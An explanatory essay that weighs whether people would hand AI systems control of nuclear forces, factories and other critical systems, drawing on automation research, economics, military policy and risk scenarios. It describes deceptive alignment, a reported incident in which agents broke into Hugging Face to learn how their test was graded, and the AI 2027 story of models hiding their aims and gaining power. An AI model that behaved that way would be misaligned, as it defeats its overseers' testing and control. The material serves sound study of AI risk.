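# Would people give AI systems control of weapons, factories and other critical systems?

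## What giving a machine control means

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include a step in which AI systems come to control a critical system, meaning one whose failure or misuse can kill many people or disable a society. The usual examples are nuclear forces, power grids and chemical plants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes wide disagreement about whether such a catastrophe could happen. Some experts regard human extinction as a plausible result of AI systems escaping control, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report names three conditions for a harmful loss of control. The AI systems must be capable enough to undermine human control,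 they must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". The dispute over whether people would hand over control concerns the third condition.

### The argument that nobody would hand it over

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "Humans Will Remain in Control" as one of the standard objections to AI extinction risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a broader, related argument, which it calls "checkpoints for intervention". According to this argument, even if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could one day exist and have goals that conflict with human values, people would still decide whether and how to build it, and would have several chances to stop it along the way. The paper quotes a sceptic who asked in 2016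 whether humans wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off.

Connecting an AI system to a weapon or a plant is one of those occasions, and a fairly concrete one. Written out, the argument about it runs like this:

1. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it controlled a critical system.
2. An AI system could control a critical system only if people gave it control.
3. The people in charge of critical systems would not do that. They would keep the final decision for themselves.
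4. People who keep the final decision keep control.
5. Therefore AI systems will not cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion follows if premises 1 to 4 all hold, so a critic needs to refute only one of them. Premise 3 makes the argument intuitively appealing. Peter W. Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, defends it for nuclear weapons in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He argues that no political leader would surrender the most important decision of their life to an AI. He thinks a leader considering a nuclear strike would be about as unlikely to even ask an AI for advice.

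The argument needs premise 4, even though it looks like a truism. Without it, leaders could refuse to give up the final decision, as Singer predicts, and a catastrophe could still follow because the person making that decision approved a machine's mistake. Whether the premise is true depends on what "control" means, a question that researchers on automation and organisations studied long before the current worry about AI.

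### The four stages of a decision

Delegation means letting a machine take over a step in a decision from a person, and most decisions have several steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether people have handed a decision to a machine. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes the remaining human work as well as reducing it, and can add new demands of coordination. They therefore judge how far to automate a stage mainly by the effect on human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong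 decision.

Consider a warning of a nuclear missile attack, in an invented country where only the head of government may order a retaliation.

The first step is gathering information. Satellites and radars produce more readings than any staff could look at, so software filters them and passes on the ones that resemble a launch. The people at later steps won't hear of a real launch if the filter drops it, and they will all get a false alarm if it lets through a patch of reflected sunlight.

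The next step is analysis, in which software sorts the readings into missiles and noise, counts the missiles, computes where and when they will land, and attaches a level of confidence. Somebody had to choose the threshold for raising an alarm, which is hard because real attacks are so rare. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that an attack comes on one day in a million, that the software catches 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. Even with a detector this accurate, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, observe that designers often fail to consider how rare an event is when they trade false alarms against misses.

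The head of government chooses an action using a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information and recommends an action to the person who formally decides. The screen offers three options, which are to wait, to strike the enemy's missile silos, or to strike everything, and one is marked "recommended". In principle the head of government may do something that isn't on the list, but with only a few minutes to decide, nobody is likely to think of it.

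Carrying out the order stays entirely manual in this country. Officers authenticate it and crews turn keys. No computer can launch anything.

Suppose the filter mistakes sunlight for five missiles. The head of government is shown five missiles, a high confidence rating, nine minutes to impact and a recommended response, and gives the order. Nobody forces the order, and everyone in the chain follows every rule about human decision. But if the filter's output had been different, there would have been no meeting. The machine shapes the outcome at the first two stages, although a person still handles the last two.

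So even if Singer is right that leaders wouldn't let an AI choose or advise, AI could still influence their decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to build AI tools into nuclear command and control to process more information faster, and that those tools may distort both the information people use and the options they consider. A nuclear-security specialist at RAND, the US research institute, said in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might persuade leaders that they will lose if they hesitate, which would make war more likely with humans "still quote-unquote in control".

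But automating the early stages can also help. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave people more time to decide. Much seems to depend on whether the person has another way to check the warning. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov saw five missiles on his screen, but technicians could find nothing on radar or through telescopes, and he could ask himself why anyone would start a nuclear war with only five.

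### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners usually describe the human role in terms of "the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction. For other systems, the terms likewise mean that a person must approve each action, can interrupt actions, or can do neither in time.

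The US military draws its lines slightly differently. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition covers weapons with or without a supervisor on the loop, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the directive's earlier version. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. In terms of the four stages, the machine can do most of the gathering, analysis and carrying out, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous because a person selects the targets.

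Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks that the Department should drop the term "loop" altogether (*The End of the Loop*, 2026). One of his two main complaints is that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The same driver is in the loop if the loop is "driving the car", but only on it, watching, if the loop is "managing speed and distance". His other complaint is that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much the human has to do. Someone who clicks after one second is in the loop, and so is someone who refuses after an hour of study.

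The second complaint matters for rules that rely on the phrase. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, forbids US agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" strengthens the rule because it covers the stages before the decision. But the rule, at least in that wording, sets no standard for what the human must know or check. DiNapoli would prefer a standard of meaningful human control, which commanders and developers would ensure by various means from development through use.

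Human Rights Watch faced the same difficulty in 2012. It decided to count a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the human might as well be absent. It cited Singer, who trusts presidents to keep the nuclear decision. He had said that the operator of C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has only a veto and half a second to use it, and that few operators were willing to challenge the machine. His two views are consistent, since a gunner under fire is in a different position from a president, but they suggest that a veto can give one person much more control than another.

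### Formal and real authority

Economists make a distinction that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. The paper is about firms, where shareholders have formal authority over the board, the board over the executives, and the executives over the divisions, but those at each level often approve what the level below proposes.

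Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who face several possible projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one of them is so bad that nobody would pick blindly. With effort, the principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If neither knows, nothing happens. When the principal holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

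*u* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what the effort of learning costs her. The middle term is the interesting one. In a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of cases the agent's proposal goes through, although the principal could have refused it every time. Put in some illustrative numbers. If she is informed half the time and he is informed 95% of the time, his proposal settles 47.5% of cases. If she is informed only 10% of the time, it settles 85.5%. Her formal authority is exactly the same in both.

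The principal in this model approves because approval is worth α*B* on average and refusal is worth nothing. Real authority can therefore move to whoever has the information even when the principal is neither lazy nor stupid. This somewhat weakens the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to let a machine decide.

The model also shows what the sceptic can fairly say back. It assumes that α is above zero. A leader who believed that following the machine would on average be worse than doing nothing would refuse, and would be right to. (Doing nothing is worth zero in the model. A leader who thinks that missiles are about to destroy the country's forces will not see it that way.)

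Aghion and Tirole list several things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and two of them, overload and urgency, apply rather well to a missile warning. They give the example of an outside member of a thesis jury, who usually has to accept the thesis if he or she first gets involved once it is finished. The model also gives a way to sort AI tools. Software that helps a leader check a warning independently raises *E* and gives real authority back to the person, which is roughly what Chatham House hopes for, while software that delivers only a conclusion raises *e*.

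People who keep the final decision keep control in the sense of formal authority, more or less by definition, but they have real authority only when they know enough, and have enough time, to say no.

### Grant, drift and unauthorised access

An AI system could come to control something in three different ways, and the argument that people would refuse bears on them very unequally.

Most people picture a deliberate grant, in which somebody with formal authority transfers a decision to a machine through an order, a contract or a setting in a control room. The grant has a date, and usually a named person who made it. Singer's prediction is strongest here, because a person has to consider the transfer and approve it.

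Control can also drift to a machine without anyone deciding to hand it over. People keep formal authority, but real authority moves to the machine as they stop checking its work. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that specialists in nuclear deterrence fear militaries will either give AI the power to launch or keep that power with humans who rely on AI so heavily that they launch on its recommendation. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much.

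Psychologists have named two habits that would drive drift. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, either by acting on a wrong output or by missing something the machine failed to report. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Parasuraman and Riley call both kinds of over-reliance "misuse". Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It resembles what Parasuraman and Riley call "disuse", the neglect of automation, which false alarms commonly cause. Algorithm-averse officers would drift slowly, if at all. Only experiments can settle how strong each tendency is.

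Unauthorised access would give an AI system control that nobody granted it. The system might exploit a flaw in a plant's software, use a stolen password, or talk an employee into opening a connection. This could happen even if leaders refused to hand over control, so it challenges the premise that AI systems can control only what people give them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI system's permissions, such as authorisation to run code or move money, from its access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. People tend to think about permissions when they ask what they have handed over, but a system with few permissions and broad access may be able to reach much more.

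Real cases may not fit neatly under one heading. For example, an engineer might give administrator rights over a chemical plant's network to a maintenance program. Those rights include access to the machines that run the valves, although the engineer never meant the program to operate the valves. After a year without incident, the engineer might also have stopped reading the logs.

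## The case that people would keep control

The case that people would keep control of critical systems rests mostly on two recent arguments. The first is that political leaders jealously guard the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second is that civilian companies adopt dangerous technology slowly, and that the law can ruin a firm that delegates recklessly.

### Leaders and the nuclear decision

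Peter W. Singer's June 2026 essay for AI Frontiers responds to studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models (the systems behind chatbots) resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer doesn't dispute the number, but he thinks we can learn little about war from it, because no government would put a language model in the position the simulation did.

Some of Singer's reasons may not last. An AI system with launch authority would have to withstand enemies feeding it false data, which engineers have found very hard to achieve, and nobody has data from nuclear wars to train it on. A US statute and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi are also obstacles. Singer grants that the technology may advance and that governments may change or ignore the laws, so he rests his case on politics, which he doesn't expect to change.

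Singer argues that leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to defer to an AI on a Supreme Court nomination, let alone on a nuclear strike. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry and probably lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. Singer thinks Biden and Xi easily agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither would have considered the alternative.

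He adds that armed forces have little to gain from using AI with nuclear weapons. AI helps them when they must find a moving target, hit it, check the result and repeat this thousands of times, but nuclear planners mostly aim at large targets picked long in advance.

His supporting figures are weaker than his political argument. He cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", but that finding is about information in general, not weapons. He also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions, but China might well not advertise such a project. The political argument doesn't depend on either figure, since a leader who handed over the launch decision would be giving away power for no obvious benefit.

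Singer is less convincing when he says that leaders wouldn't consult an AI. A commenter on the essay imagines an adviser that knows more than any human, predicts events uncannily well, is always present and answers almost at once. It seems unlikely that a leader would refuse to consult it, even as one adviser among many. Self-confident people often take advice, and Singer reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

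### Eisenhower's delegation to his commanders

Leaders have delegated launch authority before, although to people rather than AI systems. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and over the next few years his administration sent them written instructions. According to declassified US records, the commanders could use the weapons to defend the United States or its forces against attack, or to retaliate for a nuclear attack, if time or circumstances prevented a decision from the president. The administration kept the arrangement secret, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson retained versions of it.

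Eisenhower had commanded the Allied forces in Europe and was confident in his own judgement. He delegated because a surprise attack could kill him or cut his communications, and if he had kept the decision to himself, nobody could then have made it. The public outcry that Singer relies on can't restrain a leader if the public doesn't know he has delegated.

Time pressure may be growing, by Singer's own account. He writes that warning systems traditionally gave leaders roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and that hypersonic weapons which manoeuvre around sensors cut this to under ten minutes. He concludes that hurried humans will decide badly. A government might also respond as Eisenhower did and settle part of the decision in advance.

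Delegation to officers is in some ways not a fair precedent for delegation to machines. An officer can doubt a report, call a colleague or wait a few minutes, and he knows that he'll have to answer for what he does. Eisenhower could rely on his commanders' judgement in situations that their instructions didn't cover. A simple automatic system would apply its designers' rules to sensor data that might be wrong. A more sophisticated AI system might use something like judgement, but a president might still have little reason to trust it.

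But a ruler who fears his generals might prefer a machine that does only what he told it to do, because an officer with launch authority could start a war on his own initiative or join a coup. Singer notes that Chinese leaders very much want machines that follow orders. The autocrat's unwillingness to share power, which Singer counts as a protection, would then be a motive for automation.

The precedent shows that leaders have shared the nuclear decision, but they might still refuse to share it with a machine. The argument that they would refuse looks strongest for a first strike, when the leader is alive and has time to think, and weakest for retaliation after an attack that may have killed the leader.

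### Trials before trust

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the argument for civilian industry in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting organisations to adopt those products. Adoption can stay slow even if invention speeds up, and they expect it to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm.

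In a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the methods behind current AI. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make each version safe enough before they could collect more data on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises two reasons for such delays: developers must wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

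Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never control a power plant.

They would rather use audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access than have a person approve every action. In most settings, they argue, requiring approval for everything would lose much of the benefit of automation, so reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less safe competitor would win. These safeguards make their case stronger than the simple version, in which people stay in control by keeping the final say, because it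 doesn't depend on formal authority alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why medicine adopts AI slowly, and ought to, with an example that also counts against their argument. Epic, a maker of hospital software, produced a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. One of the inputs during development was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had been drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. It had passed validation and was already in use when these failures came to light.

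Success in low-stakes work is limited evidence that a system can be trusted with high-stakes work. If a system completes 1,000 independent tasks without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a system that failed 0.3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 1,000. But this calculation assumes that later tasks resemble the earlier ones, so the record is much weaker evidence of how well the system would run a power grid during a war.

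A good record in low-stakes trials is even weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell when little is at stake. In a made-up example, 80 of 100 candidate systems are sound, 15 are clumsy, and 5 behave well only until they have real power. Low-stakes trials weed out the 15 clumsy ones, but the 5 dangerous ones are still among the 85 that remain, so the dangerous share rises slightly, from 5% to nearly 6%. More trials of the same kind won't lower it, because the dangerous systems will pass those too.

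Researchers call this last kind of behaviour deceptive alignment. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and put defences outside the system in case detection fails. In the example, any test that the 5 fail more often than the 80 will lower the dangerous share. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the stakes to rise in steps, so if a system's conduct changed along the way, people might notice while the damage was still small. This would not expose a system that waited for the last step. The main dispute seems to be whether developers can build a test that catches such a system, and the essay gives reasons for optimism but doesn't provide a test.

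The pace of the trials is also uncertain. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, mentions the suggestion that an AI system that became superhuman at coding might acquire general skills that let it advance in other fields without much feedback. Its developers would then spend less time collecting examples of its failures, but customers might still want a track record before they trusted it with anything dangerous.

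Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their view because of events in 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) had said that controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) got onto the internet during a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to find out how the test was graded. Nobody had given these agents high-stakes work, and the harm came from the test itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) that such events could easily occur in financial markets too.

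In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published two months after the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a system. They had earlier written that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they now describe the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that needs research and money.

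Kapoor and Narayanan haven't abandoned the framework. They argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. That is roughly what one would hope for from trials with rising stakes. The warning helps only if companies respond to it, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that whether they will is an open question and a test of the framework.

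Slow adoption also doesn't stop a person who wants to cause harm, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

### Liability, licences and insurance

A firm that skipped the trials would have to consider what an accident could cost it. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that once sacrificed safety to compete, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation. They think firms did this because workers and customers bore the harm, and that the practice stops once regulation makes firms pay for that harm.

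Narayanan and Kapoor's recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was set to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. The sample is small, and Tesla, which they also describe as aggressive, was still in business, though facing lawsuits. But the loss of Cruise's licence at least shows how a company can be penalised for being too aggressive.

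Insurers could also push companies to keep people in control. An insurer that covers a chemical plant has its own money at risk, so it may inspect the plant, charge more if untested software runs the valves, or refuse cover. A plant without cover may struggle to borrow money or keep its permits.

These restraints weaken as the possible disaster gets larger, because a court can't collect more than a firm owns. A firm worth $50 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a careless company is so powerful that it destroys civilisation along with itself before it can be punished in the market. They see such concentrated power as the bigger danger and want policy to prevent it.

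Governments sometimes limit companies' liability on purpose, even though liability encourages caution. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the nuclear power industry would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers wouldn't cover the full risk and companies were reluctant to build without protection. Nuclear plants still had to meet strict licensing requirements.

Penalties also require somebody to trace the harm to its source. This is fairly easy after a car crash but very hard with social media. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms cause. With AI agents, the law may also be unsettled. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should clarify this, which suggests that the companies' liability is still uncertain.

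Liability deters states at war the least. If an enemy's faulty weapon destroys a city, its residents have little prospect of suing that enemy. US law shields the government from damages claims over its forces' combat activities in wartime, insurers commonly exclude war damage, and armies don't need a licence that a regulator could revoke. Officers may face a court martial and leaders may lose office, but they will weigh those risks against the risk of losing to a rival that delegates more to AI.

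Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They compare accidents with civilian AI to accidents at nuclear power plants, where the harm was local and no arms race developed. Singer discusses armed forces, but argues only that they will keep AI out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. He describes them as adopting it rapidly elsewhere. Neither argument gives much reason to expect that people will keep control of conventional weapons.

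### What would refute the view

Singer's main claim would be false if a nuclear-armed state let a machine order a launch, even if only in retaliation. If a leader relied on an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis, only Singer's further claim about advice would be false.

The case about industry would be seriously weakened if operators gave a new kind of AI system control of a dangerous process without staged trials, and their competitors followed within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rate of adoption a key metric, and in 2025 they knew of no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. It would also count against their argument if companies whose agents had done serious harm kept their licences, customers and insurance. The most damaging evidence would be a system that passed a long series of trials with rising stakes and then misbehaved once it had control,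 but by the time people found out, it could have done serious harm.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their prediction is about how people use AI, not what AI can do, so a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view and a disappointing product shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to it. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

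Evidence about political leaders may arrive very late. The US government took roughly four decades to declassify Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders.

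## The case that people would hand control over

President Eisenhower delegated because he feared that a decision from Washington might come too late. Writers who expect AI systems to end up running critical systems think many leaders and managers will come to share that fear, and could act on it without being foolish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, makes this argument and illustrates it with a story in which military leaders hand control of retaliation to AI systems step by step. The leaders know that a malfunction could start a war, and they would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back.

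### Speed, volume, cost and a good record

Speed is the most obvious pressure. If a rival's machine can attack within a second, a side that waits a minute for human approval will lose whatever a faster defence could have saved. Hendrycks and colleagues think this pressure grows as each side's AI systems speed up the fighting and leave people on the other side less time to think. They mention MonsterMind, a program revealed in a 2014 leak, which the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically and which might later have struck back automatically too. Their example of what can go wrong is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. The market soon recovered, but a war that started the same way might do its damage before anyone could step in.

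Speed matters much less when events are slow, because a minute's delay makes almost no difference in a contest that lasts a month. The pressure to hand over control for the sake of speed is therefore far stronger for responding to cyberattacks and incoming rockets than for setting a country's war aims or choosing the site of a new factory.

There can also be too many decisions for people to review, even when they have enough time for each one. Suppose ten engineers at a plant can each review 50 of the control software's decisions a day. If the software makes 500 decisions a day, they can review them all. If it makes 50,000, they can review only 1%, although nobody chose to reduce oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this on battlefields full of sensors. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect it in business, where AI systems would do too much work,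 too fast, for people to oversee closely.

The plant could hire more engineers, but cost is a reason to use AI instead. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of computing. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay taxes on human labour and follow rules about wages and safety, while software faces few such burdens. They think firms that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and that investors would move their money elsewhere.

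A good record then makes the remaining checks look wasteful. Suppose (again with made-up numbers) that checking one decision costs $50. If two decisions in a thousand are wrong, the firm spends $25,000 for each mistake it catches. If the software improves until only one decision in 100,000 is wrong, the firm spends $5 million for each mistake it catches, and a manager can sensibly cancel the checks if the average mistake costs less than that. But the average may depend on disasters that haven't happened yet. If one mistake in a hundred would do $1 billion of damage, the average mistake costs at least $10 million and the checks are worth paying for. The firm could easily run for years without learning that its mistakes can be that expensive.

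### Two rivals and the cost of accidents

A small example shows how these pressures could lead two sensible parties to an outcome that neither wants. All the numbers are illustrative. Two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. If they are equally fast, they get 5 each. If only one of them delegates its decisions to a machine, it gets 8 and the slower side gets 2. Each act of delegation also brings a risk of accidents, which costs both sides an expected *x*. If *x* is 1, the results are as follows, with A's result first:

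| | B keeps a human | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a human** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A delegates** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by delegating, whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B keeps a human in control, and 3 instead of 1 if B delegates. B is in the same position, so both delegate and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had kept a human in control.

Delegating always wins a side 3 more of the prize and does it *x* in harm. Both sides will therefore delegate if *x* is below 3 and keep a human in control if it's above 3, even without a treaty. Neither side counts the harm to the other, so delegation can look worthwhile even when it destroys everything they are competing for. At *x* = 2.8, both delegate and each ends up with −0.6, but a side that held back alone would get −0.8.

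The argument that people would keep control amounts to the claim that, for critical systems, *x* is above 3 and the people in charge know it. But they can act only on their estimate of *x*, which may be wrong. If *x* is 4 and both sides think it's 1, they delegate expecting 3 and get −3. A long run of good results lowers the estimate whether or not the risk of a rare disaster has fallen, so over-trust in machines can make competing sides more likely to delegate.

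Liability can change the result between companies, but it can hardly do so between states at war. If a court made each company that delegated control also pay for the harm to the other company, the cost of delegating would double and the threshold would fall from 3 to 1.5.

In a starker example from Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders believe that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. They might then accept the 10% risk. If delegating to AI removed the risk of defeat entirely, it would be the better bet for any leader who thought losing control was less than about ten times as bad as losing the war. If both sides took the gamble and the risks were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of them lost control. The figures are hypothetical, and the argument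 depends mostly on the 99%. Few governments are that sure they would lose, and one with a secure nuclear deterrent has less reason to be.

At least one government has made a judgement of this kind in writing. A January AI strategy from the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, requires its lead projects to show progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the memo calls the change "a race". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In terms of the example, he thinks *x* is below 3. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* includes the criticism that this approach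 measures success by how fast the military adopts technology, not by how reliable it is. A department can adopt AI quickly and still leave the gravest decisions to people, so the memo is stronger evidence of pressure to hand over control than evidence that people will hand it over.

### Systems that behave well in tests

Competition gives people a reason to delegate, but they also need a system that seems fit for the job. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concedes a good deal to the sceptics on this point. If developers can't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, he expects them to have trouble selling the robots, so few cats would die. He also grants that a developer whose product causes a disaster may be among the victims.

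Carlsmith worries most about AI systems that are useful and pass every test but would seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover. He compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines or military strategies. The chimps do this well, though they have no particular wish to be helpful and would take power for themselves if they got the chance. In a pandemic, somebody will want to use the chimps, and in an election or a war, those who refuse to use them will tend to lose. Carlsmith thinks people might use such systems even if they strongly suspected the danger. He points out that many people have risked death for power, glory or their country, so we can't assume that nobody will make a choice that might kill them.

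*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) tells a detailed story of such a handover. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its most advanced system, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

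Agent-5 gains power mostly by being good at its work. It advises members of Congress and military leaders, who come to feel they couldn't do without it. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, so they have lost most of their real authority. It persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI systems make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones in which an AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. In 2030, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

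In the story, unlike in the two-player example, the machine supplies much of the evidence people use to estimate *x*. Agent-5 makes sure its overseers see whatever will lead them to trust it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can show that a handover is conceivable but not that it's likely. It presents itself as one of many possible futures, and its writers say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such advanced AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario also has a second ending, which branches off at the committee's decision. In that ending, the company slows down and humans stay in control. The bad ending depends on a close vote,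 and on an AI that is far more capable than any person and successfully hides its aims.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests mostly because they need humans, as one of them summarized it in a later post (*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*). Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse an order. If AI systems do that work, governments will have less reason to care what people want. On their account, this could happen even if no AI system deceives anyone or plans to take power. The best real-world support for the argument is the record of states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

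A ruler also has a motive to replace officials with AI systems, which, if the ruler can control them, don't take bribes or build up their own following. Elections could carry on as before while politicians relied more and more on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem and used one institution to restrain another, this could shift the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who had lost a job. Those people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so they would find it harder to restrain the state if it stopped serving them.

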